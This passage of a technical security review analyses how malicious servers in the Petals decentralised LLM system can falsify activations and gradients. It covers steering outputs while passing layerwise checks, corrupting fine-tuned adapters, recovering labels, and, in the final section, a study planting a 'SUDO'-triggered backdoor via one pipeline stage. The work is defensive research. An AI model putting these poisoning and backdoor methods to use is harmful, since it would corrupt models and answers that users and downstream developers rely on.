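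A zero-knowledge proof gives a stronger guarantee. The server proves mathematically that it followed the prescribed calculation, and the client can check the proof without repeating the calculation or seeing its private data. These proofs suit weak clients well, but take far too long to produce. For the zkLLM system, Ong et al. and Karvonen et al. both report two main steps of 986 and 803 seconds for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Repeating these steps for each of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 and 18 days. Anchuri, Campanelli et al. (2026) still put the proving time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and propose checking samples instead.

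*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also reduces the work by proving only a sample of the layers, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its proofs apply to integer calculations, while ordinary servers use floating-point numbers. A server could answer a request in floating point and later repeat the calculation in integers for the proof. The proof would then apply to the integer calculation, so the client would still need a tolerance to compare its result with the original answer.

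| Method | Who repeats the computation | Suitable for a client that can't run the whole model? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A second server for each stage | Yes, if another server holds the same blocks |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR, as published | A checker with the whole model | No |
| The same fingerprints for each stage | A second server for each stage | Probably, after new measurements of honest differences |
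| TAO | A challenger with comparable hardware, then a committee for one operation | Only if someone else acts as challenger |
| SVIP | Nobody | Yes, but it needs a trusted party and can't identify the server |
| TensorCommitments | Nobody | Yes in principle, but not yet for chains of separate operators |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Nobody | Yes for the client, but far too slow for the servers |

Stage-by-stage replay is the most practical choice for Petals as it stands. The client has the inputs, other servers may have the same blocks, and the method doesn't need a new kind of proof. In a small swarm, however, some blocks may be on only one server, so the client would have no other server to check against.

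### Why small accepted errors can become large

It seems reasonable to expect a nearly correct final result if every stage was nearly correct. But later stages can enlarge an error. Suppose each of ten servers adds an error of up to 0.001 and can also multiply the error it receives by a factor of $g$. The final error can be as large as

$$0.001\,(1+g+g^2+\dots+g^9).$$

This is 0.01 if $g=1$ but about 1 if $g=2$. A tolerance for each stage limits only the error that stage adds, not the growth of earlier errors.

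Zamir (2026), in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, proves that the growth can be extreme. In the notation used here, the note considers a check that accepts every step for which

$$\lVert \hat h_i-M_i(\hat h_{i-1})\rVert\le\delta,$$

where $\hat h_i$ is the vector a server actually returned and the length of a vector means its largest entry. This is also what a client tests when it replays each stage from the recorded input. Zamir shows that any network of a simple type can be rewritten so that it gives exactly the same answers, yet someone can steer its output while passing this check at every layer.

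The rewritten network has an extra number that is 0 in an honest run. Each middle layer doubles it, and the last layer multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds the result to a token's score. Suppose a dishonest machine writes 0.001 instead of 0 after the first of 20 layers. Eighteen doublings turn it into 262, and a final weight of about 0.15 turns that into 40. If scores normally lie between −20 and 20, this is enough to move a token from the bottom of the range to the top. A second extra number lets the machine lower scores too. Only the first machine made an error, which was within the tolerance. The later layers all calculated correctly, so a replay finds no error in them.

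Someone has to build this weakness into the model. Zamir doesn't show that BLOOM or Llama already contains anything similar. But a person who uploads a modified model could include it without changing the model's benchmark scores, and honest servers that loaded the same copy would confirm each other's results. The proof also doesn't rule out better checks that limit how errors grow from one layer to the next. *Seal, Then Sample* accepts Zamir's point and leaves a related question open. Its proofs allow a range of values in the normalisation steps, and it is not known whether all of them lead to the same tokens.

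For ordinary models, Yao and colleagues found that rounding differences between honest machines didn't grow steadily with depth, and that small changes that a check would permit were difficult to combine into a different prediction. But their tests used 32-bit numbers. The bf16 format has 16 fewer mantissa bits, so its rounding steps are 65,536 times as large and a check has to allow for much larger differences. Shi and colleagues found that deviations no larger than ordinary rounding differences could still break text generation, and that existing checks mostly failed to identify the server responsible.

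A client can partly protect itself by also comparing the final scores from two chains with no servers in common. If the scores clearly favour different tokens, the client can reject the result even though every stage passed its own check. This comparison doesn't identify which server caused the disagreement. If the client lowers the tolerance until one server fails, that server may be an honest one with an unusual GPU.

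## Bans, reputation and the choice of trusted servers

Catching a false result doesn't help for long if the client uses the same server again in the next session. Petals clients keep a record of which servers have failed, and users can list servers to use or avoid. Both methods work only if the client can identify a returning server, which a dishonest operator can easily prevent.

### What a client remembers

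When a request fails, the client bans the server and looks for another. According to Petals' *inference session*, a log of code changes, the ban is temporary and gets longer with each consecutive failure, but the log lists no durations. If the first ban lasted ten seconds and each further failure doubled it, the tenth ban would last almost an hour and a half.

In the pseudocode that Borzunov and colleagues published in 2023, a client bans a server in its own list of known servers and does not report the ban to the shared directory or to other clients. The client keeps its queues of servers only while it runs. A server that has failed many users therefore looks the same as any other server to a new user.

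Short bans suit the dropped connections they were designed for, because a volunteer's server often reconnects within minutes. Keeping bans private helps because if clients shared them, an attacker could shut out honest servers by reporting failures that never happened. The developers also warn in the same log that a client with only a few servers could ban all of them because of one error. The user would then learn only that no servers were available, not the real cause.

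### Lists of allowed and blocked servers

The released software has two settings that let users make more lasting choices about servers. The `allowed_servers` option, recorded in Petals' *Commit Graph*, restricts a client to servers the user names. The `blocked_servers` option, which Petals' release notes list as a later addition, excludes named servers. The client automatically bans servers only for failed requests, so a user who catches a wrong result by replay has to add the server to `blocked_servers`.

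The lists identify a server by a cryptographic key. Petals' *Launch your own swarm*, a tutorial from July 2023, explains that the software generates a new identity each time it starts unless the operator saves the key in a file. A blocked server can therefore return under a new identity after a restart. A list of allowed servers is much harder to get around, because a stranger can't take over a trusted server's identity without its private key. The trusted operator must save the key, or the server will no longer match the entry on its users' lists after a restart.

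If a client allows only trusted servers in the public swarm, those servers must together hold every block, but by default they choose their blocks according to what the whole swarm needs. Suppose a university runs the only trusted server with blocks 29 to 35. If many strangers also hold those blocks, the university's server may move to blocks that fewer servers hold, and the client no longer has a complete trusted chain. Operators can prevent this by fixing the range of blocks or switching off automatic moves, and Petals' *FAQ* describes both options.

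### A reputation score based on replays

A reputation score would let clients use what they learned from earlier requests. The developers did not propose one in either Petals paper, the FAQ or the introductory pages. The validators they suggested in 2023 would test servers and ban those that answered incorrectly, but would not rank the rest. The FAQ describes the planned reward points as a centralised system like the "kudos" of AI Horde, a volunteer network for running AI models. The developers chose this design because it was easier to build and maintain. Such a system could also store reputations, but they did not plan for that.

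A simple score could count replays. If a server has passed $s$ replays and failed $f$, let its score be

$$R=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

The added 1 and 2 give a new server a score of 50% and stop a single result from moving the score to 0% or 100%. The next table shows the average outcome of 1,000 replays, assuming the check makes no mistakes.

| Requests the server falsifies | Failed replays | Score |
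|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 89.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The score works well against operators who cheat to save work. A server that skips its blocks on every request falls to 8% after ten replays, while an honest one rises to 92%. The score would also identify servers with faulty GPUs or the wrong weights, whose operators may not know anything is wrong.

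The score is almost useless against an operator who falsifies one request in 10,000, because to one decimal place that server has the same score as an honest one. The two would be even harder to tell apart if checks made mistakes, as they do in practice. If a check wrongly fails one honest replay in 10,000, an honest server will fail as often on average as this dishonest server would with a perfect check. The score also counts all requests equally, so a server could answer 9,999 questions about recipes correctly and falsify one about the dose of a medicine without scoring any lower than if the false answer had been about a recipe.

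Clients could exclude a server permanently after one failure, but then mistaken failures would do much more harm. If honest servers wrongly failed one replay in 10,000, about 63% of them would fail at least once in their first 10,000 replays. The client would need to confirm each failure with a third server or by running the blocks itself before excluding the server.

### New identities and good conduct

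An operator can abandon an identity as soon as its score falls below that of a new server, so the worst lasting penalty is starting again at 50%. Clients can increase this penalty by requiring a higher score. A new server needs eight passed replays without a failure to reach 90%, and 98 to reach 99%.

How long this takes depends on how often clients check. Suppose a server handles one 200-token session at a time and the chain generates 1.24 tokens per second, as in the developers' twelve-server test. If clients replay 1% of sessions, the server needs about a day and a half of constant use to reach 90%, and 18 days to reach 99%. An honest newcomer has to wait just as long. If clients never use servers below the threshold, newcomers can't earn a score unless someone sends them test requests.

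An operator can prepare many identities and keep them in reserve, or behave well for months and then cheat when it benefits them. After 1,000 passed replays and one failure, a server still scores 99.8%, while an honest newcomer with ten passes and no failures scores 92%. Giving recent results more weight makes a failure count for more, but the operator can recover by waiting for more passes. If each new replay makes up 10% of the score and the old score makes up the other 90%, one failure takes a perfect score down to 90%, and ten more passes bring it back to 96.5%.

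Clients would also have to share their results, because few users replay enough sessions to score servers on their own. Someone who runs 50 sessions a year and replays 1% of them checks one session every two years. But sharing lets attackers submit false reports. If an honest server has passed 100 replays and an attacker uses fake clients to report 100 failures, the server's score falls to 50%. Fake clients can also report passes for a dishonest server. The system could accept only reports that a trusted party has confirmed, but this would bring back the costs and privacy problems of disputes over pledges.

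### Trusted servers and private swarms

Before the public launch, Petals told people with sensitive data on its introductory page to use only servers whose operators they trusted, either in a private swarm or within the public one. In a later version of the page, Petals recommended the private swarm, described the public one as designed for research and academic use, and referred readers to a wiki page on security, privacy and AI safety. On the download page for the last packaged release, Petals gives a shorter warning that other people will help process users' data, but doesn't mention that those people could alter the answers.

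The developers recommended private swarms mainly to protect private data, but a private swarm is at least as useful against false outputs. It keeps out strangers who make up results or start hundreds of fake servers. It also gives operators a reason to be careful, since everyone knows who runs each machine and can stop working with that person.

The main cost is the hardware. According to the tutorial, BLOOM-176B needs about 200 GB of GPU memory in total at one byte per parameter, so ten consumer cards with 24 GB each are enough. When Borzunov and colleagues tested ten RTX 3090 cards on a fast network, a single client generated 1.65 tokens per second, and ten simultaneous clients generated 1.17 each. At 100 Mbit/s and a delay of 100 milliseconds, which is closer to what ten laboratories on different continents could expect, each of the ten clients generated 0.34 tokens per second. Offloading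 on one of these cards generated 0.043, so ten laboratories that each contributed a card would each generate text about eight times faster than by offloading on their own card.

A private swarm can still be open to outsiders. To set one up, someone starts the first machines and gives their addresses to the other members, who enter them when starting their own servers and clients. The tutorial describes no password or list of members. If the machines are reachable from the internet, anyone who learns an address can apparently join, and clients may then choose the newcomer's server for its announced speed. Members can prevent this by running the swarm inside a local or virtual private network. They can also list one another's servers as the only ones their clients may use, which protects the clients even if a stranger joins.

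Trusted members can still cause wrong results. An intruder might break into a member's computer, or an employee might change the server program. If ten institutions each run one server, and each server has a 1% chance of being compromised this way in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 10%. A swarm without duplicates has only one possible chain, so every session would pass through the compromised server. A faulty GPU can also produce wrong numbers, and a member can load an outdated copy of the weights by mistake.

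Replays are therefore still worthwhile in a private swarm, and their results are easier to act on. Members can check the server's logs, rerun the disputed blocks and replace the machine, and an operator can't escape by restarting under a new name. But a replay needs a second copy of the blocks. Keeping two copies of every block would take 20 cards in this example and raise the chance that at least one server is compromised to about 18%. The second copy is usually still worth having, because the client could then notice false results.

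### Running the first or last blocks locally

A user who can't assemble a whole private swarm can still run part of the model. Petals lets clients send data along custom paths through the model, so a program could run a few blocks on the user's own GPU and use servers for the rest. This takes some extra programming. A user could also start an ordinary server for those blocks, but would have to make sure the client always used it.

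According to the FAQ, one BLOOM block takes up 3 GiB by default, including 0.5 GiB for attention caches, and each GPU needs another 2 to 3 GiB for temporary data. An 8 GB card can hold one or two blocks, and a 24 GB card can hold seven, which is a tenth of the model.

If the client runs the first blocks itself, no server receives the prompt's embeddings. This makes it harder for an operator to read a prompt in time to decide whether to falsify the reply. But the attack by Qu and colleagues still recovered most of the text after 20 layers, so seven local blocks are unlikely to hide a prompt from someone with enough time.

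Running the last blocks locally prevents a server from setting the token scores directly. However, the client's blocks still take their input from the last server, and they process a false vector the same way as a correct one. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, one malicious server ruined most answers even when honest servers ran a fifth of the model or more after it. A user with a 24 GB card could run only a tenth of the model. Local last blocks make it harder for an operator to choose a particular sentence, but probably do little against one who just wants to ruin the answer.

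A user with room for seven blocks has to divide that memory between the prompt and the output, perhaps putting four blocks at the start of the model and three at the end. For preventing false outputs, the memory may be better used for random replays, in which the client loads the weights of one suspected server at a time and checks the blocks where the error would arise.

### Confidential-computing hardware

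In both papers, the Petals developers named two technologies that might protect users' data in future. One was secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute on data that none of them can read. It is very slow for large neural networks, and hiding the data does not by itself prevent a machine from returning a wrong result. The other was privacy-preserving hardware. Borzunov and colleagues cited Nvidia's confidential-computing products as an example.

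Such hardware runs a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or change. For Petals, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The server's processor and GPU start an approved version of the server program in the protected area.
2. The hardware computes a hash of that program and signs it with a key built into the chip. This is called attestation.
3. The client checks the signature and the hash, and then sends its activations encrypted so that only the protected program can read them.

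With attestation, the operator can no longer edit the line that returns the result or read prompts to decide which results to falsify. The client doesn't have to repeat any computation or choose a tolerance, because it checks which program is running instead of what the program returned. Attestation could also make bans last, because each chip has its own key and a banned operator would have to get another chip instead of just restarting the server.

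Most volunteers lack the hardware. Nvidia introduced the feature for data-centre GPUs, and none of the five GPU models in the developers' real-world test supports it. A swarm that required it would exclude the home computers that Petals was designed for. A mixed swarm could offer protected chains to users who ask for them, but only if protected servers held all the blocks, because one ordinary server in the chain could falsify the result.

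Clients would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved program. Attestation doesn't detect a faulty GPU, and it doesn't verify the weights unless the program checks them. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors by tampering with the hardware, which is much easier for a volunteer with the machine at home than in a guarded data centre. Much of a server's software, such as its networking, normally runs outside the protected area, so an operator can still use it to delay or drop requests.

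### How later systems admit servers

Anyone can join Petals by running the server program. Some later systems for running models on other people's machines test each machine before sending it users' requests.

*Validation, Reputation, and Miner Lifecycle* describes how Nesa, a network that divides models among machines, tests new machines. Each one first receives a dummy task with a known output. If it answers correctly, it gets a starting reputation and can receive real queries. Otherwise, it has to wait and Nesa flags it for review. During normal work, a coordinating program checks the shape of each result, the response time and the machine's reputation. For high-risk queries, it may also repeat the work on a second machine or request a cryptographic proof.

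The trial would catch broken servers and servers that always make up their results, both of which Petals admits without any check. But an operator can pass the trial honestly and start cheating afterwards. The routine checks wouldn't reveal this, because a false vector can have the right shape and arrive on time. Protection against such an operator therefore depends on the repeated runs, which only some requests get. Nesa files the document among its exploratory notes, so the working network may operate differently.

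Chutes, a company that runs AI models on machines owned by anonymous operators, relies on hardware instead. The company says it checks a machine's attestation before releasing an encryption key to it, then sends random challenges to test whether the software is unchanged and the right model is loaded. An operator who passed the first check and then swapped in a cheaper model would risk failing a later one. Unlike a reputation score, this method doesn't rely on an operator's past conduct to predict their future conduct. But it requires suitable hardware and someone to run the service that issues the keys and challenges.

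*Fortytwo* (2025) uses reputation in a system where several complete models answer the same question. The machines compare the answers in pairs, and those that have been accurate in the past have more influence on the ranking. A capability test makes it harder to join with many fake identities. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the method got 85.9% right, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among the same models. These results don't carry over directly to Petals, where servers return intermediate vectors instead of complete answers. Another machine can't judge a vector from halfway through BLOOM without running the same blocks. The capability test would be easier to adapt. If a swarm tested all new servers at the same moment, an operator with one GPU would struggle to pass as a hundred servers, though they could still pass as one honest server and cheat later.

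## How a server can corrupt parameter-efficient fine-tuning

A false result during text generation can spoil a reply or a whole conversation. During fine-tuning, the client uses the servers' results to train an adapter that it keeps, so a dishonest server can affect what the adapter does months later, on other servers and for other users. The server can also falsify gradients as well as activations, because it returns both.

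### One training step, forward and backward

Suppose a user wants BLOOM to sort reviews into positive and negative ones. As Borzunov and colleagues described this kind of task in 2022, the client trains two sets of parameters. One is a soft prompt, for example 16 vectors of 14,336 numbers each. The other is a small classification head, which converts the last activation into a score for each label. One training step goes as follows:

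1. The client puts the soft prompt before the embeddings of each review in a batch. Together they form $h_0$.
2. The servers run their blocks in order, and the client receives $h_n$.
3. The client applies the head and computes the loss $L$, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the correct labels.
4. The client computes $g_n$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_n$. For each number in $h_n$, it gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number changed slightly.
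5. The client sends $g_n$ to the last server, which returns $g_{n-1}$. The server before it turns $g_{n-1}$ into $g_{n-2}$, and so on until the first server returns $g_0$.
6. The part of $g_0$ at the soft prompt's positions is the soft prompt's gradient. The client moves the soft prompt and the head a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

On the way back, each server applies the chain rule from calculus. Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian of server $i$, the table of how much each number in $h_i$ changes when each number in $h_{i-1}$ changes slightly. Then

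$$g_{i-1}=J_i^{\top}g_i.$$

For one BLOOM token, the Jacobian would have about 206 million entries, so the software computes the product without writing the Jacobian out. The Jacobian depends on the activation that went into the server's blocks, so the server needs both $h_{i-1}$ and $g_i$ to compute the product.

The backward pass is slower than the forward pass, so an operator who wants to avoid work saves more time by skipping it. When Borzunov and colleagues trained soft prompts for BLOOM on three servers in 2023, the forward pass ran at 196 to 293 tokens per second and the backward pass at 57 to 85, a more than threefold difference.

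The simplest shortcut is the same in both directions. With residual connections, $h_i = h_{i-1}+\Delta_i(h_{i-1})$, and so

$$g_{i-1}=g_i+\left(\frac{\partial \Delta_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right)^{\!\top} g_i.$$

A server that skips its blocks returns $g_i$ unchanged, which is only the first term. Both Petals papers mention false results from backward passes as a risk, but the developers tested gradients only with servers that shut down.

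### A worked example

An example with single numbers shows what a false gradient does. The client trains one number, $p$, which starts at 0.5. Server A computes $h=2p$ and server B computes $y=3h$. The client's target for $y$ is 6, so its loss is $(y-6)^2/2$.

In the forward pass, A returns 1 and B returns 3. The loss is 4.5, and its gradient with respect to $y$ is $y-6=-3$. The client sends −3 to B. B's output changes three times as fast as its input, so B returns $3\times(-3)=-9$. A returns $2\times(-9)=-18$. With a step size of 0.01, the client changes $p$ to $0.5-0.01\times(-18)=0.68$, which is closer to the ideal value of 1.

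Now suppose B computes the forward pass correctly but returns +9 instead of −9.

| | B returns | A returns | New $p$ | New $y$ | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is honest | −9 | −18 | 0.68 | 4.08 | 1.84 |
| B returns a false gradient | +9 | +18 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 8.32 |

Every forward output was correct, and A did all of its work correctly. The client still moved $p$ the wrong way.

The value +9 is the gradient B would have returned if the client had wanted $y$ to be 0. B can calculate it without knowing the client's real target, because the gradient for target 0 is $3y$ and B computed $y$ itself. If B does this at every step, $p$ falls to about 0.006 after ten steps, and the chain's output is 0.03. With correct gradients, ten steps bring the output to 5.97. B's operator has replaced the client's training goal, and the training works as well for the new goal as it would have for the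 real one.

If the server instead reverses the sign of the honest gradient at each step, the first step is the same, but then $p$ moves away from 1 faster and faster. After ten steps, $p$ is −9.8 and the output is −59. This ruins the adapter without steering it towards anything in particular.

In both cases, the client can tell that something is wrong because it computes the loss from correct outputs, and that loss rises from 4.5 to almost 18 even in the more controlled attack. An operator who wants the client to keep the adapter has to corrupt it in a way that barely changes the average loss.

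### How far a false gradient reaches

Suppose server $i$ returns $g_{i-1}+\varepsilon$ instead of $g_{i-1}$, and the servers before it are honest. The error in the gradient that reaches the soft prompt is

$$J_1^{\top}J_2^{\top}\cdots J_{i-1}^{\top}\,\varepsilon.$$

This error is exactly proportional to $\varepsilon$, apart from rounding. The effect of a false activation is harder to control, because it passes through later blocks, which can respond quite differently to large changes than to small ones. A server can reverse the gradient for everything before it in the chain just by multiplying its own honest gradient by −1, and its operator doesn't need to know what the other blocks do.

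False gradients travel only towards the start of the chain. Petals lets users insert their own trained modules between blocks. Suppose server 2 is malicious in a chain of three servers, with a soft prompt at the start, a trained module between servers 2 and 3, and a classification head at the end.

| Trained parameters | Does a false gradient from server 2 affect them in the same step? | Do false activations from server 2 affect them in the same step? |
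|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, before server 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Module between servers 2 and 3 | No | Yes |
| Classification head | No | Yes |

False activations affect every trained parameter because they change the inputs to the module and the head, as well as the loss, on which all the gradients depend. A false gradient at first changes only the soft prompt. From the next step onwards, the honest servers compute from that changed prompt, and training adjusts the module and the head to it.

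In prefix tuning, the client trains extra vectors for many blocks instead of only for the start of the model. The client sends these vectors to the servers, which treat them like activations. According to Petals' commit notes, a client can compress the gradients for activations and leave those for prompts (the extra vectors) uncompressed, so a server evidently returns the two separately. A malicious server could therefore pass a correct gradient to the previous server and falsify only the gradients for the vectors in its own blocks.

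### What an operator can aim for

To corrupt an adapter without raising the average loss much, an operator has to pick out particular training examples. The servers can do this because they can recognise the topic of a review from its activations, as at inference, and the last server can also work out the labels.

With two labels, let $\pi$ be the predicted probability that a review is positive, and let $c$ be 1 if it really is positive and 0 if not. Write $w_+$ and $w_-$ for the rows of the client's head. For the activation from which the head reads its answer, the standard loss gives the gradient

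$$(\pi-c)(w_+-w_-).$$

Since $\pi$ lies between 0 and 1, the first factor is negative for every positive review and positive for every negative one, so the gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions. The last server can use this to sort the reviews into two groups by label without knowing the head, then read one or two reviews to tell which group is positive. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, cite a method that recovered labels from gradients with 100% accuracy.

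Suppose one review in 50 mentions a certain company, and the server reverses the gradient only for those reviews. The soft prompt then learns to misclassify reviews of that company and to classify the rest correctly. If the loss on the company's reviews rises from 0.3 to 2.0 while the loss on the others stays at 0.3, the average rises only to 0.33. The attack may fail, because the client itself trains the head with correct gradients, and the head will partly compensate for the damage to the soft prompt.

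In training, the first server has the most direct control over a soft prompt. It returns $g_0$, which the client uses to update the soft prompt with no honest block in between. It also sees the current soft prompt at every step, because the soft prompt is part of $h_0$. At inference, the last server has the most direct control over the output, because it can favour a token by choosing $h_n$.

With the simplest kind of optimiser, which subtracts the gradient times a step size $\eta$, the server can replace the soft prompt $p$ with a value $p^*$ of its own choice in a single step by returning

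$$g_0=\frac{p-p^*}{\eta}.$$

In the worked example, A could move $p$ from 0.5 to 0.1 by returning 40. The operator may not know $\eta$ at first, but can calculate it by comparing the soft prompts from two successive steps. Adam, a more common optimiser, rescales gradients so that each number moves by at most about the step size in each step. To move a number in $p$ by 0.5 with a step size of 0.01, the server needs about 50 steps and has to be in the chain for most of them.

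The operator would also need a suitable $p^*$. Since the model is public, they could train one on their own copy, or as an ordinary client of the swarm. Finding a suitable $p^*$ is easier if the user is training the model to write text, because the client then usually keeps the public output matrix. If the client trains its own classification head, the operator has to guess how that head will respond. Nobody seems to have published a test of this attack on Petals, so it is unclear how complicated a behaviour an operator could plant in a soft prompt.

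### Why splitting a batch gives little protection

During fine-tuning, the client code in Petals' *sequential autograd* splits a batch into parts of at most 1,024 tokens and can send the parts to different servers. A batch of 32 reviews with 128 tokens each, plus 16 soft-prompt vectors per review, comes to 4,608 positions and needs five parts. A malicious server may therefore receive only a fifth of the batch.

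But the client adds up the gradients from all the parts, so the server can make up for its small share by returning larger numbers. If each of five parts has a correct gradient of −2, the total is −10. A server that handles one part and returns +18 instead of −2 changes the total to +10.

Splitting the batch also involves more servers. Suppose 5% of servers are malicious and the client picks three at random for each part. About 14% of parts pass through at least one malicious server, but about 54% of steps include at least one such part. At the speeds from the 2023 test, a step with this batch takes about a minute, so a run of 1,000 steps takes about 18 hours and gives a malicious operator many chances to influence it.

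### Errors that outlast the server

During inference, the effects of a false vector end with the session unless the user keeps the text, but during fine-tuning, the client writes the error into its own parameters. Each step starts from the parameters the last one left, so even small false gradients add up if they all push in the same direction.

Later honest steps can undo some of the damage. If B returns one false gradient in the worked example and then leaves, $p$ is 0.32. Two honest steps bring it to 0.72, slightly past the 0.68 it would have had after one honest step at the start, so the client needs about two extra steps to make up for one false gradient. If the false gradient comes at the end of the run, however, the client saves the adapter with $p=0.32$. Honest training also corrects only errors that show up on the training examples. If the server has changed how the adapter handles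 a phrase that doesn't appear in the rest of the data, later steps are unlikely to change it back.

The optimiser can also prolong the effects of a false gradient. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients and takes smaller steps when that average is high. At its usual setting, each new gradient contributes 0.1% of the average. A gradient 100 times the normal size has squares 10,000 times the normal size, so it raises the average about elevenfold and shrinks the following steps to about 30% of their normal length. After 1,000 more steps with correct gradients, they would still be less than half their normal length. A single false response can therefore slow training for most of a day. Clients that cap the size of each gradient, as many training programs do, largely avoid this slowdown.

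A corrupted adapter can spread after training. The developers wanted users to publish adapters on the Hugging Face Hub, a website for sharing models, where others can search for them by task and base model and use them "for inference or further training". A soft prompt of 16 BLOOM vectors takes up less than half a megabyte at two bytes per number. The file contains the trained numbers but no record of which servers helped produce them. Someone who downloads it gets the corrupted behaviour even if they run the whole model on their own hardware. If they train it further and publish the result, the corruption may pass into the new version.

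Borzunov and colleagues hoped in 2022 that this kind of sharing would gradually make the base model more capable, and suggested that the swarm might eventually adopt updates to the main model. Corrupted adapters could then affect the weights that everyone uses. The 2023 paper also lists distillation, which trains a smaller model on a large model's output, as a use of large models. A server that falsifies activations during distillation can influence the smaller model without returning a gradient.

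### Training on false activations

If a server returns false outputs in the forward pass, the client trains an adapter that suits those outputs but later uses it with correct ones.

In the two-server example, B could skip its work throughout the run, returning $h$ instead of $3h$ in the forward pass and returning gradients unchanged in the backward pass. The client then sees $y=2p$ and trains $p$ until $y$ is 6, at $p=3$. The loss is 0, so the training seems to have gone perfectly. When an honest server later takes B's place, the chain computes $y=6p=18$, which is three times what the user wanted.

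With false gradients, the client could see the loss rising. Here the loss looks excellent because the client measures it through the same dishonest server, B. The adapter works while B is in the chain and fails when an honest server replaces it, so the user may blame the honest server.

If B handles only half of the steps and an honest server handles the rest, no value of $p$ gives the correct output with both. The average loss is lowest at $p = 1.2$, which gives an output of 2.4 with B and 7.2 with the honest server. The user ends up with an adapter that works properly with neither server, and the average loss never gets close to 0.

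If a server held seven of BLOOM's 70 blocks and skipped them, the client would tune its soft prompt for a model of 63 blocks. It is hard to predict how badly the soft prompt would then perform on all 70, because that depends on which blocks were skipped and how much of the training went into compensating for them. Small mismatches are probably harmless, since honest servers also differ slightly from one another.

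### Adapters that servers apply themselves

A client that uses a published LoRA adapter relies on servers to apply it, because LoRA adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices inside the blocks that servers run. According to Petals' commit log, the client only names the adapter, using the `active_adapter` option.

A malicious server could ignore that setting and run the plain model, apply a different adapter, or use an altered copy of the right adapter under the same name. The code for the LoRA layers is part of the Petals program, so an operator can edit it like the rest of the server. *Peft update*, a proposed change to Petals, would revise the file that contains this code.

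Substituting one adapter for another falsifies activations rather than corrupting training. Servers don't train the adapters they host, so the published file is unchanged, and the effect ends when the client moves to an honest server. Each server applies only the corrections for its own blocks, so one malicious server can't replace the whole adapter. But if a client is training a soft prompt on top of a hosted adapter when a server substitutes another, it trains on false activations, and the user keeps a soft prompt fitted to an adapter they didn't choose.

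### Experiments on systems that train whole models

No published experiment seems to have measured the effect of false gradients in Petals. The closest evidence comes from systems that also split a model into stages on different machines, but where each machine trains the weights of its own stage, so the damage goes into the model itself. In Petals, the original weights stay fixed and only the client's adapter can be damaged, so the user can discard it and start again from the intact model.

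Lu and colleagues fine-tuned several models this way, on hardware with several types of GPU. In a set share of the training steps, an attacker took over a random stage other than the first or last and either reversed the sign of the activations or replaced the gradients with random numbers. The table shows the resulting perplexity for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

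| Training text | No attack | False activations in 30% of steps | False gradients in 30% of steps | False activations in 70% of steps | False gradients in 70% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 40 | 56 | 25 | 2,504 | 788 |
| Scientific abstracts | 35 | 29 | 23 | 843 | 275 |
| Web pages | 53 | 989 | 105 | 3,226 | 2,065 |

At 70%, both methods ruined the model. The results at 30% are much harder to interpret. Across this model and a smaller one, the attacked version did better than the undisturbed one in seven of twelve comparisons. Lu and colleagues suspect that the undisturbed models overfitted (learned their training examples too closely) and that the interference happened to limit this. If so, the baseline was poor and the experiment is weak evidence about attackers who interfere only occasionally, though it does suggest that occasional crude sabotage may do no visible harm.

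*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of false result. It trained a model with 600 million parameters from scratch on 128 machines, in 16 stages of eight. A quarter of the machines at each stage were malicious, and a quarter of those were active at a time. With no attack and no defence, the loss on new text was 3.82 after 5,000 steps.

| What the malicious machines returned | Loss with false activations | Loss with false gradients |
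|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.76 | 3.94 |
| Random numbers | 7.78 | 9.60 |
| The correct vector with its sign reversed | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| Their own vector from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 10.16 |
| The correct vector plus random noise | 3.89 | 10.81 |
| Random numbers based on the correct vector's mean and spread | 7.68 | 4.18 |

The same trick could ruin training in one pass and do almost no harm in the other. Zeros in the forward pass gave a loss of 11.76, which is what a model would get by assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, so the training failed completely. Zeros in the backward pass did little harm because they add nothing to the total gradient, and the other machines' gradients still trained the model. Random noise did little harm in the forward pass but ruined training in the backward pass, probably because honest gradients are often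 tiny and the noise drowned them out.

Reversing the sign of the gradient did surprisingly little harm, although it ruined the worked example. One likely reason is that most of the machines at each stage were honest, and the system averaged their results. A Petals client may not have an honest majority at each block. If a malicious server is the only one holding a block, all of the client's gradients pass through it, and reversing them reverses the training of every parameter before that block.

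These figures are therefore a poor guide to how much damage a Petals user should expect. But false gradients did more damage than false activations in three of the six rows, so a client can't treat false gradients as a minor additional threat.

### A backdoor planted during post-training

Both of those studies looked at sabotage, which a user can notice from the loss. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether a machine that controls one middle stage could plant a backdoor that stays hidden while the model learns its intended task. Post-training here means further training of a finished model, in this case on conversations about finance.

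They used a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters and divided it into four stages of four layers each. The attacker controlled the second stage, so it saw neither the plain text of the prompts nor the model's replies. The attack had two phases:

1. Before the joint training began, the attacker took its own copy of the public model and trained only the second stage, for 500 steps. It used a dataset of dangerous requests with good and bad responses. The model learned to give the harmful response if the request ended with the word "SUDO", and the safe one otherwise. The attacker then subtracted the original weights of the stage from the new ones to get the change that creates the backdoor.
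2. During the joint training, the attacker added a tenth of this change to its stage's weights every 25 steps. After ten additions, a third of the way through the 750 steps, it had inserted the whole change.

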